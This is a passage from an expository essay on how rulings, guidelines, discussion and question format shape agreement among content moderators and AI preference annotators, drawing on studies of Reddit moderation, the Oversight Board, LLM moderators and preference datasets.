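Accuracy in this sense is useful to a company that wants thousands of people to apply one policy, which is Coyne's extension role. But it isn't evidence that users or the moderators themselves think the policy is right. Miguel was offended by a post calling for the sterilization of autistic people, but he left it up because autism was not one of the characteristics the policy protected. An auditor applying the same policy would have marked his decision correct, even though it did not reflect his own opinion of the post.

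### Disagreement and panel review on Reddit

On Reddit, a site made up of separate discussion communities, volunteer moderators usually write the rules they enforce, but they still disagree about how to apply them. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, knew of only two studies that had measured how often. In one, pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of comments, with a kappa of 0.46. In the other, the disagreement rate was 13%, although Koshy and colleagues also give it as 16%. When the studies compared moderators' judgments with what had happened to the comments, disagreement was higher, at 26% to 28%.

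The kappa of 0.46 is close to the rough figure of 0.45 for InstructGPT's annotators. The tasks are too different to compare closely, but enforcing a written rule evidently doesn't guarantee much more agreement than choosing the better of two responses.

Most of the eight moderators whom Koshy and colleagues first interviewed thought disagreements were rare. One, from r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to argue against their opinions, noted that moderators seldom learn what their colleagues have decided. Usually only one moderator rules on each comment, so a disagreement can go unnoticed for years.

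Koshy and colleagues built Venire to find these disagreements without having several people review everything. It uses a language model trained on past decisions to predict how each moderator on a team would vote. If the model predicts a split, or if a moderator is unsure, the comment can go to a panel, which decides by majority vote. Moderators see how the others voted only after voting themselves, which keeps their first judgments independent. They can discuss the rule afterwards.

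The researchers first simulated the system with a public dataset of 107,620 social media comments, in which five people had rated each comment for toxicity. They picked one person's rating at random as the initial decision. For comments sent to a panel, they added a second rating, and a third if the first two disagreed. The result counted as consistent if it matched the majority of all five ratings. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels worked about as well as sending all of them, if the system chose comments whose initial decision differed from the model's predicted majority.

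Choosing the comments with the most predicted disagreement didn't improve consistency, because a small panel can correct an unusual decision but can't do much about an evenly divided community. If 60% of a large group would remove a comment, a single moderator matches the majority 60% of the time and a panel of three only 65%. If 80% would remove it, the panel raises the figure from 80% to 90%. When the community is evenly divided, the moderators need to talk about the rule or accept that different panels will reach different answers.

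In a second experiment, 34 crowdworkers applied r/ChangeMyView's actual rule against rudeness and hostility. To imitate a real moderation record, the researchers had only one person label each of the 3,280 training comments. Panels then had to review about 60% of the test comments to do as well as reviewing all of them. The model and the crowdworkers were both about 62% accurate at predicting whether a comment would divide people. Always predicting consensus would have been about 61% accurate, because the paper's other figures imply that about 39% of the comments were divisive. Using the model to choose which comments went to panels still worked better than choosing at random.

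Six moderators then tried Venire in a mock queue of real r/ChangeMyView comments, with a model trained on that community's decisions. They mostly used its predictions to decide whether to ask for a panel. One called the model "a distilled version of past moderation decisions" and thought it would help newcomers learn a community's culture. Another said that, if unsure, they would probably follow a confident prediction. This would save time, but it could also turn an accident of earlier moderation into a rule that nobody had discussed. Koshy and colleagues also worry about moderators deferring to the model, though most of the six said it didn't influence how they voted.

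### Published rulings at the Oversight Board

Meta, Facebook's parent company, settles some hard cases more formally through its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that began work in 2020. The board reviews a small number of disputed decisions and publishes its reasons. Under its charter, the board treats its earlier decisions as highly persuasive when the facts and policies are substantially similar. Meta must carry out the board's decision on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's policy recommendations.

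Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, though responding to a recommendation doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, some of the board's advice led product teams to make better use of a system called Dynamic Multi-Review to improve accuracy and reduce wrongful removals.

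If the fever ruling had come from such a body, anyone could read why it preferred B and which later cases relied on that ruling. They could also argue that the next case differed, perhaps because the parent had given the child's weight. The Oversight Board can take this much care partly because it hears so few cases. A labelling project could publish short reasons at far less expense, but it would still have to decide who could challenge its rulings.

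### Rewriting policy with an AI moderator

Language models can now apply written guidelines, which makes the work of clarifying those guidelines easier to see. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure in which policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the guideline and revise it, repeating the process until they are satisfied.

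The experts might label the breakup post acceptable while GPT-4 marks it as hateful. They would then read the model's explanation, notice that the policy has no exception for romantic upheaval, and add one. This is a ruling like any other, except that the experts record it in the policy instead of a chat room. OpenAI says the process can shorten policy development from months to hours.

The final agreement between model and experts is, by itself, weak evidence that the revised text works more generally, because the experts revised it until they and the model agreed on those examples. They would need to test it on new ones. A model can also make the same mistakes consistently, and more copies of it would largely share them. The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained people, while well-trained people beat it in every area tested, often by a small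 margin.

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models made for this kind of work. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the models read a policy each time they judge a post, so a developer can change the rule without retraining them. An ordinary safety classifier is not given the policy and has to infer the rule from thousands of labelled examples, much as a reward model does. Updating an ordinary classifier after the January 2019 change would have required new labels for posts about breakups, but with gpt-oss-safeguard a developer could have edited a sentence of the policy.

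People's interpretations are still part of the system. OpenAI trained an internal forerunner, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments about how policies applied. It also measures accuracy by agreement with expert labels. In one internal test, the models had to apply several policies to each text, and an answer counted only if it matched the experts on every one. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

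| Model | Matched the experts on every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |

The scores look low partly because the test is strict. If a model matched the experts 93% of the time on each of ten policies, and its errors were independent, it would match them on all ten only 48% of the time.

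OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard reading the policy directly. The labels may contain rulings and habits of interpretation that were never written into the policy, or a specialized classifier may be better at its one task. A developer could test the first explanation by adding the missing rulings to the policy and checking whether the gap shrinks. The model's written reasoning might help the developer find those rulings, though OpenAI warns that it can include claims that don't reflect the policy.

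### Error rates in European reports

The EU's Digital Services Act has required online services since February 2024 to publicly report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation at least once a year, according to the European Commission. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* adds that the first reports in a common format were due at the end of February 2026.

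The new format includes precision, the share of flagged posts that break a rule, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system finds. Both figures depend on who decides whether a post breaks a rule. When a platform enforces its own policies, its own reviewers normally decide, so a precision of 95% would mean that they upheld 95 of every 100 automated removals. This would be an accuracy score much like Miguel's, but for software instead of a moderator.

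Appeals let the people affected by a moderation decision challenge it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*, users made 165 million appeals to platforms during the act's first two years, and platforms reversed their decisions in about 50 million cases (30%). People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so 30% is not the error rate for all moderation. The figure also leaves out harmful posts that moderators failed to remove.

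Users can also take disputes to independent outside bodies. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports more than 1,800 such reviews involving major platforms, and the platforms lost 52% of the disputes that were resolved. The higher rate may arise because outsiders read the rules differently, or because only determined users pursue a case that far. To separate the two explanations, the outside bodies would have to review a random sample of ordinary decisions.

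### Where the comparison fails

Facebook asks its moderators to enforce rules, not to say whether they like a post. Preference annotators often have to do both in a single choice. A guideline may tell them to penalize false claims, which works much like a moderation rule, and to reward warmth, which leaves more room for taste. If a reviewer overturns an annotator's choice, it may be unclear whether the annotator misapplied the rule about false claims or just preferred a cooler tone.

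Users whose posts are removed can also appeal, and 50 million reversals suggest that appeals expose many doubtful decisions. A parent who would have preferred response A never finds out that an annotator chose B, so nobody outside the project is likely to challenge the fever label.

The comparison therefore fits best for labels about explicit rules, such as Sparrow's ban on medical advice. It fits worst for something like a choice between two birthday poems, because an auditor's taste in poems is no more correct than the annotator's.

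## Experiments on guidelines and discussion

Moderation records show what people decided after a ruling, but not what they would have decided without it. To find that out, researchers have to give different people the same items under different instructions. Several researchers have done this, though mostly with tasks other than choosing between two AI responses.

### Six pairs, six guidelines

Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, compared annotation projects to legal systems built on precedent. Each team settles its own edge cases, and its rules may gradually diverge from other teams' rules. To test this, six pairs of researchers each acted as a separate research group. They scored replies in short English conversations, most of them written by chatbots, from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. The starting definitions were deliberately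 loose. Information content, for example, was defined only as the amount of information a reply conveyed.

The partners in each pair scored 50 replies separately, then discussed their differences for up to 30 minutes on a recorded video call. Groups 1 and 2 rescored the same replies in a new order, repeating the process until their kappa, averaged over the three qualities, reached 0.7. Their agreement dropped when they scored 50 new replies, though they needed fewer discussions to bring it back up. Some of their earlier agreement was evidently specific to the replies they had discussed.

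Groups 3 to 6 got new replies after every discussion, and none of them reached 0.7 in five rounds. Every researcher then scored 400 more replies, and each pair wrote a guideline. The six guidelines defined high information content quite differently:

| Group | What earned a high score for information |
|---|---|
| 1 | Saying something specific to the conversation |
| 2 | Covering the question with valid information in four or more sentences |
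| 3 | Giving three or more distinct pieces of information |
| 4 | Making sense in the conversation and adding something new |
| 5 | Showing reasoning, for instance through several clauses |
| 6 | Being long and full of specifics |

Groups 3 and 6 looked only at the reply, while Groups 4 and 5 also considered what came before it. A short, relevant reply that added nothing new therefore got at least a 3 from Groups 4 and 5 and a low score from Groups 3 and 6. Both are fair readings of "the amount of information".

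The choice of definition could reverse a comparison between two models. In Group 4's ratings for information, GPT-3 averaged 4.31 and one version of the chatbot Plato 2 averaged 2.63. In Group 6's, GPT-3 averaged 2.56 and the same version of Plato 2 averaged 4.18. If the two groups had been picking the more informative of two responses, they would often have disagreed.

Lee and colleagues then had workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, score the same 400 replies, each using one group's guideline. For Groups 3 to 6, the workers' average kappas were:

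| Quality | Workers with the same guideline | Workers with different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The differences are in the expected direction, but they aren't equally solid. On appropriateness, workers using Group 5's guideline agreed with workers using Group 6's at 0.57, higher than the agreement among workers sharing either guideline (0.38 and 0.47). On information content, the advantage of sharing a guideline comes entirely from Group 4, whose workers agreed at 0.54. Without that group, the averages are 0.23 for a shared guideline and 0.26 for different ones. Workers sharing Group 1's guideline also agreed less with each other on information content (0.09) than with workers using Group 2's (0.13).

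The humanlikeness results give the common-law idea its strongest support. Without Group 4, the figure is still higher within groups (0.30) than between them (0.23). For Groups 1 and 2, it is 0.19 and 0.30 within the groups and 0.09 between them.

All of these kappas are low, even though the workers had to agree with the researchers at above 0.7 in a trial before getting the main task. Careless work may be part of the reason, but the written guidelines also probably left out much of what the pairs had settled. The researchers in Groups 4 and 5 scored information content similarly although the two groups had never spoken, yet workers using their two guidelines agreed at only 0.17. Group 5's guideline listed features that deserved a "lower" or "higher" score without explaining what separated a 3 from a 4.

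The experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers who wrote the guidelines were all co-authors of the paper, so some may have known what it was meant to show. Only three workers qualified for Group 1's guideline and four for Group 2's. No pair worked without discussion, so it is hard to tell what effect the discussions had. Among Groups 3 to 6, agreement between pairs on information and humanlikeness was already low in the first round and stayed low. These pairs started apart rather than drifting apart as the legal comparison suggests, and talking to a partner did not bring them closer to the other pairs. In generalizability theory, this is variance due to the team.

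### Prescribing one reading

A clear guideline can produce much higher agreement among strangers. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave them all the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition.

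| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group is the most informative. Its members knew they were supposed to apply criteria, but they agreed with each other no more than the people giving personal opinions did, and disagreement within both groups was about much the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. That probably applies to preference annotators who must choose the more "helpful" response with only a sentence explaining the word.

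Annotators in the experiment reached 0.78 agreement without a chat room, so the written guideline was enough to produce it. A guideline by another author might still have led to different verdicts.

Röttger and colleagues call the two approaches descriptive and prescriptive. Descriptive annotation surveys what annotators believe, while prescriptive annotation has them apply a single belief written in the guideline. They recommend choosing one deliberately, because a dataset that does neither properly can't be read as a survey or as a policy. Anthropic's 2022 project left terms undefined and gave guidance on Slack, so it seems to have done neither properly.

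The descriptive approach may need dozens or hundreds of annotators from the relevant population to capture the spread of opinion on each item. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 people rate the toxicity of only 15 examples. Most preference datasets have at most a few labels per pair, so they would be poor surveys of opinion even if annotators never received a ruling.

A guideline also influences annotators in ways its author didn't intend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked at 14 language-understanding datasets of questions written by crowdworkers. On average, about 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one obvious wording pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the workers' questions. In one dataset about resolving references in a text, 36% of the instruction examples asked for a name, as did 59% of the workers'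 questions.

This could mean that such questions suit the task. Parmar and colleagues therefore collected new questions from ten graduate students, using instructions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of questions about the duration of events when the instructions had examples, and in 38% when they didn't. For the dataset about references, 32% of questions asked for a name with examples, and 8% without. Ten people is a small sample, but these are large differences.

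The pattern also inflated models' test scores. Smaller models trained on the full datasets scored about 7% lower on test questions without the dominant pattern, and larger ones about 3% lower.

These workers wrote questions rather than judging answers, so the percentages don't apply directly to preference labeling. But annotators on preference projects often write the prompts too. If a guideline illustrates medical caution with a question about a child's fever, annotators may write many questions about children's fevers. The example would then determine how they judge such cases and make those cases more common in the data.

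### What training adds to the text

Human annotators usually get training as well as a guideline, and they remember it. A language model can be given the guideline without the training, which makes it a handy way to find out what the guideline leaves out.

In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) tried this with 793 medical abstracts in which experts had marked and classified every mention of a disease. They compared GPT-4o's annotations with the experts' using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed mentions and false ones. The strict version counted a mention as correct only if the model marked exactly the right words and chose the right category.

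| What GPT-4o received | Strict F1 | F1 ignoring category and exact boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| A brief task description | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| The experts' guideline | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| The guideline as revised by a model | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| The guideline as revised with a human expert | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The right-hand column hardly changes. GPT-4o could already find most of the diseases, and the guideline mainly helped it follow the project's conventions about where a mention starts and what category it belongs in. Some of those conventions depended on knowledge outside the guideline. The model often skipped the word "tumor", which the experts had marked as a disease because their medical vocabulary lists it under a disease term.

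Kim and colleagues argue that if annotators need training, the guideline must be deficient, and its writers should add the missing knowledge. That goes a little far, because some of the model's errors may have been failures to follow instructions, and extra text didn't always help. For mentions that combine several diseases, strict F1 fell from 0.42 with the original guideline to 0.07 after the human revision. Still, the revisions raised the overall score by 0.12 without any change to the model, so the original text must have been missing something useful.

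A follow-up paper, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026), extended the method to three medical datasets and to models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families. A model compared its annotations with the experts' on ten documents, explained its most common type of error and added a general rule to the guideline. One such rule covers lists of symptoms, such as "anemia, lymphadenopathy, rash" in a description of patients, and includes exceptions. The researchers tested the revised guidelines on 100 different documents. They found that guidelines improved the annotations, that reasoning models followed them better, and that ten documents were enough to make useful revisions.

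A preference project could test its written rulings in the same way. A model would label new fever questions using the original guideline, then again with the ruling added. What the model learned about medicine in training might also affect its labels, so new human annotators would be a better check.

### Does discussion correct mistakes?

When annotators agree after discussing a disagreement, someone may have noticed a mistake, or someone may have given in. It is easiest to tell which happened when the task has known answers.

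In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers who had given different answers and let them argue in a chat window. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The official rules are intricate. For example, a national official counts as living in her country, but a city official doesn't necessarily count as living in her city. Discussion raised the workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when workers only read one opposing argument and reconsidered. In a word-association puzzle with up to ten possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, although only 12 people took part.

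Simple conformity can't explain gains like these. When one partner is right and the other wrong, their average accuracy is 50%. If a coin toss decides who gives in, both end up right half the time and wrong the other half, so the average stays at 50%. It can rise only if the partner with the right answer wins more than half the time.

Groups of three are different, because a dissenter can go along with a majority. Suppose that annotators are right 70% of the time, independently of each other, and that every dissenter simply joins the other two. Among groups that start out split two to one, the majority is right in 70%. Before the discussion, the share of correct answers in these groups is

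$$0.7 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.57$$

Accuracy rises by 13 points to 0.70, although nobody has considered an argument. A project that reports better accuracy after group discussion therefore needs to show how often a correct minority persuaded an incorrect majority.

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce this pressure. They recruited 316 crowdworkers for the main experiment and analyzed 308 group discussions. Some groups did the same kind of task about where people had lived, while others decided whether product reviews contained sarcasm, which has no agreed definition. Most groups had three members, one of whom disagreed with the others. After two rounds of discussion, everyone gave a final answer without seeing anyone else's, and they could mark a case "irresolvable".

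People gave different reasons for disagreement in the two tasks. Before any discussion, 49% expected missing context to cause disagreement about where someone had lived, compared with 4% for sarcasm. For sarcasm, 43% expected contradictory evidence in the text to cause it. After the discussions, 43% blamed a fuzzy definition of sarcasm.

Disagreements that workers attributed to personal taste or a fuzzy definition were harder to settle. The odds of a unanimous answer were about a ninth as high when everyone in a group blamed taste as when nobody did, and about a quarter as high when everyone blamed a fuzzy definition as when nobody did. But the workers chose these explanations after the discussion, so some may have blamed taste because the group had failed to agree.

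The results on group pressure are mixed. Groups were more likely to settle a case when one member did much more of the talking. That could mean a knowledgeable person explained the answer, or that a persistent one wore the others down. But agreement was less likely when one person opposed two others than when two people disagreed with each other, which isn't what simple majority pressure would produce. The researchers had also promised a bonus when everyone in a group chose the expert answer, which gave people some reason to want unanimity.

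To isolate the effect of discussion, Schaekermann and colleagues had 26 other workers reconsider their answers after seeing only how people had voted, and 24 reconsider with neither votes nor discussion. They conclude that deliberation can improve accuracy and that discussion is an important part of it.

Workers who have learned something should also do better on later questions. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving workers new questions to answer alone. On the task about where people had lived, accuracy was 73.9% after discussion, 69.3% after reading an opposing argument and 66.7% with neither. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only four new questions, the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

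In the transcripts, a worker brought up reasoning from an earlier discussion in 16% of the discussions that reached the right answer about where someone had lived. A ruling can spread through a workforce this way without anyone writing a guideline. This helps when the reasoning is correct, but a persuasive mistake could spread the same way.

A preference question like the fever one usually has no answer key. Correction can still happen there, for instance when an annotator who picked A hadn't noticed that the parent left out the age. Several designs would help distinguish this from conformity:

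| Design | If people are correcting oversights | If people are conforming |
|---|---|---|
| Show some people the arguments and others only the votes | The arguments change more labels | The votes change about as many |
| Ask for a private answer weeks later | Most people keep the new answer | Many return to the old one |
| Give new cases to the same people, working alone | They apply the same consideration | They choose much as they did before |
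| Have many separate groups discuss the same case | Most groups reach the same answer | Each group follows its first majority |

None of these designs is conclusive alone. People may keep a new answer because they remember that it was the approved one, like the reviewer in Buenos Aires who decided she had been wrong all along. Separate groups may reach the same answer because they share a prejudice. But if several designs produced the same result, it would be fairly convincing.

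### Asking the person who defines the category

In the experiments on discussion, workers argued with people who had no more authority than they did, whereas a guideline author's answer can settle what a category means.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests of search technology, included a similar role in its Legal Track. The Interactive Task, redesigned in 2008, imitated the search for evidence in a lawsuit. According to TREC, organizers wrote a mock legal complaint with requests for documents, and each team had to find everything relevant to a request and nothing else. A "topic authority", playing the senior lawyer on the case, defined what was relevant, and teams could ask this person specific questions. Volunteers then judged a sample of documents, and a team that disagreed with a judgment could appeal to the topic authority.

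Volunteers judged 13,339 documents in 2008, and teams appealed 966 of those judgments, according to a blog post by the search company OrcaTec (2009). About 80% of the appeals appear to have succeeded. If so, the topic authority changed roughly 770 judgments, or about 6% of the total.

A success rate of 80% suggests that the teams often understood the topic authority better than the volunteers did. Consultation is a likely reason, but the teams also chose which judgments to appeal and would naturally pick the ones they expected to win. The rate is therefore weak evidence about the documents nobody appealed. TREC would have needed the topic authority to rule on a random sample of those documents to estimate how many of their judgments would have changed. It would also have had to let only a random subset of the teams ask questions to measure the effect of consultation.

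Even a perfect record on appeal would show only that a team could predict the topic authority's decisions. That is a sensible goal in a lawsuit, where a senior lawyer has to take responsibility for a single definition of relevance, but another lawyer might have defined it differently. OrcaTec mentions that in 2006, when the organizers gave a sample of documents to a second assessor, the two assessors agreed about 76% of the time.

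Other research on search engines treats this disagreement as legitimate. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) describes one expert's view of relevance as no more correct than another's. For the study, new assessors rejudged a TREC collection. If a search engine ranks well under the official judgments but drops under the new ones, its developers may have tuned it to the first assessors' preferences. Under this approach, the topic authority would be just one more assessor, and a successful appeal would replace one plausible judgment with another.

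### Changing the form of the question

Labels can also change when the people, the items and the guideline all stay the same. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate course, judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data in two ways. In one session they rated each response alone from 1 to 5. In another they saw both responses and chose one, or neither. Two annotators judged each pair. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

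Agreement between annotators was about the same in both formats, with a kappa of 0.38 for preferences worked out from the ratings and 0.40 for direct choices. But the same person often gave different answers in the two formats. Annotators' direct choices matched the preferences worked out from their own ratings in only 60% of cases. In 28% they expressed a preference in one format and none in the other, and in the remaining 12% they preferred a different response in each format.

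Only about a quarter of the items with serious disagreement in one format also had it in the other. A manager who collects hard cases by looking for disagreement would therefore send the guideline author a largely different list depending on how the question was asked.

Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. They may be right, but they didn't have anyone repeat the same format, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. If people also matched their own direct choices only 60% of the time when asked again, the format would have made no difference.

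A detailed guideline can also direct annotators' attention away from what they judge well. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing lawyers evaluate AI-written legal documents for 30 tasks. The lawyers scored some documents against a rubric, a list of specific criteria that other legal experts had written for the task. They also compared pairs of documents and picked the better one. The researchers used different prompts to make Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three intended levels of quality, so that they could check the lawyers' judgments against those levels.

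The lawyers' preferences recovered the intended order much better than rubric scores did. For each task, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match with the intended order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.91 for preferences and 0.15 for rubric scores. Preferences also took less than half as long as rubric scores.

Individual preferences matched the intended order only 67% of the time, against 54% for the rubric scores. The final ranking was much more reliable because it combined many judgments. Each task had 51 comparisons on average, or 17 for each pair of quality levels if they were spread evenly. If each comparison is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time.

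The result shows that a careful list of criteria can miss differences that experts notice readily. It doesn't show that experts should ignore written criteria. The researchers created the quality differences themselves, and the rubrics may not have covered what their prompts changed. A lawyer's overall impression may also reflect polish that a client wouldn't pay for. Together with the hate-speech experiment, the result is a good reason not to judge a guideline by agreement alone, because a guideline can make annotators more consistent while leaving out part of what they were supposed to judge.

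### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies access to rulings while separate teams label the same preference pairs. The closest is *Judgment Sieve* (2023), in which people discuss a disagreement and then write a guideline, much like a ruling, for similar future cases. It does not compare teams that have made different rulings with teams that have none.

Such an experiment could use 90 annotators from one pool, randomly divided into 18 teams of five:

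| Condition | What annotators can use | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| No rulings | The original guideline, with no contact | 6 |
| Live rulings | The original guideline, a team chat room and their own guideline author | 6 |
| Written rulings | The original guideline and the rulings of one live team, with no contact | 6 |

The six guideline authors shouldn't talk to each other. Each written-rulings team should get the rulings of a different live team. Everyone would label the same 400 pairs, 200 ordinary and 200 hard. The hard cases would come in 40 families of five, such as five versions of the fever question. At three minutes a pair, the 36,000 labels would take 1,800 hours.

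The researchers should choose the hard cases beforehand, with the help of people who take no further part in the experiment. If they waited to see which pairs the teams asked about, the rulings would affect which cases counted as hard. They should also hold back two versions from each family until the rulings are finished, to test whether annotators can apply a ruling to a case its author hasn't seen.

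Every annotator would label some pairs twice, once before any rulings and once at the end. In the no-rulings condition, changes between the two sets of labels would measure ordinary inconsistency, which the comparison of ratings and preferences couldn't measure. The teams with rulings would also record which ruling, if any, they based each label on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes keeping such links between labels and guidelines, which annotation projects normally lose.

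The main comparison is between agreement inside teams and agreement across them. Suppose that annotators without rulings split evenly on the fever question, so that any two of them agree about half the time. In the live condition, teammates follow their author and always agree. Agreement between annotators on different teams then depends on how the six authors ruled:

| How the six authors ruled | Agreement within a team | Agreement between teams |
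|---|---|---|
| All for the same response | 100% | 100% |
| Five to one | 100% | 67% |
| Four to two | 100% | 47% |
| Three to three | 100% | 40% |

If, in most of the 40 families, agreement rose within teams but not between them, the labels would mainly reflect who had answered the questions. A rise in both would suggest that the authors were drawing on something they shared. This could be a sensible reading of the guideline or a common background, so the authors should come from different organizations if possible. If the rulings changed few labels even though the records showed that annotators had read them, the annotators would mostly be using their own judgment.

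The teams with written rulings would show how much of this can be put in writing. If their labels matched those of the live team whose rulings they had, other people could reproduce that team's labels from the text. If the labels matched only on the versions its author had discussed, the written rulings would be too narrow.

A few pairs with a definite right answer would help show whether annotators change their labels because they have been corrected or because they are conforming. In some of these pairs, the guideline author would deliberately favor a response that contains an arithmetic error. Annotators who care about accuracy should object, at least in private. Nobody should train a model on these labels, and the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

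Finally, the researchers should ask people outside the project, such as parents for the fever question, which responses they would rather receive. That would show whether the rulings had moved the labels closer to those preferences.

The results would be less precise than one might expect from 36,000 labels. Five people who follow one ruling provide only one observation of what guideline authors decide, so each live family has six such observations, not 30. Having 40 families helps more than adding annotators to each team would.

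A developer could run a smaller version of the experiment during ordinary work by withholding new rulings from a random half of its annotators for a week. This would show how many labels the rulings changed, and the developer could afterwards apply the rulings to the labels from the annotators who hadn't seen them. With only one guideline author, it couldn't show whether another author would have ruled differently.

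## Statistical studies of preference datasets

Until somebody runs such an experiment, public datasets are the best place to look for evidence of how annotators reached their labels. They also raise a possibility that neither reading of a label covers, which is that an annotator may have to choose between two responses with no settled view of them and no ruling to follow.

### Answers without opinions

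Political scientists ran into this problem in the 1960s. Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times and found little correlation between them on several political issues. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion, perhaps out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to AI training data. It sorts labels by how much they reveal about an annotator's values:

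| Type | In the fever example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | She has never thought about dosing advice and picks at random | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | She picks A when the parent's worry stands out and B when the missing age does | Improve the question and interpret the label cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | She misreads one of the responses | Fix the task or screen annotators |
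| Genuine preference | She has nursed a sick child and wants an assistant to ask for the age | Train on the label |

The main test is whether an annotator answers consistently when a question is repeated later or reworded. This scheme does not account for an annotator who follows a ruling, because she would pass the test even if she had no opinion of her own. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the project meant something else.

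Consistency still helps when nobody has made a ruling. The even split on the fever question could come from a team in which half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, or from a team in which nobody has a view. A reward model would learn a gap of about zero from either. Suppose that a share $s$ of the annotators always repeat their choice and the rest pick at random each time. The share who give the same answer twice is then

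$$R = s + \frac{1-s}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = 2R - 1$$

If 80% repeat their choice, about 60% have a settled view. This only works if people don't remember their first answer.

### Scoring the same thing twice

Few preference datasets contain repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two that allowed something close to repeats. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people talked to chatbots and scored each response from 1 to 100 with a slider. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people in the United States rated how harmful various prompts were.

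Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent:

| Dataset | Pairs compared | Inconsistent pairs | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 16.3 points |

These totals overstate the problem, because many of the pairs were not repeats. When the researchers required the PRISM responses to be identical as well as the prompts, only 65 of the 136 cases remained. In most of the others, people had given different scores to different responses, which is reasonable.

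The PluriHarms total has a similar flaw. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results came from people who rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. Elsewhere, PluriHarms counts the same answers as consistent.

The strictest PRISM test included only repeated ratings with the same person, prompt, response and model, which left 44 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and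 evasive the second.

The classification depends heavily on what the researchers could imagine, because they called a case a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it. So it's not surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like fell into that category. They also classified only inconsistent scores, so the 57% doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

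Some of the 44 may not be separate occasions. In each turn after the first of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two responses from the same model. In one case, a participant thanked the model for its advice and gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, which mentioned tips on investing. The model probably produced that text twice in one turn, since the same text would be unlikely to appear in two separate conversations. Four of the seven cases in the paper's table of PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle.

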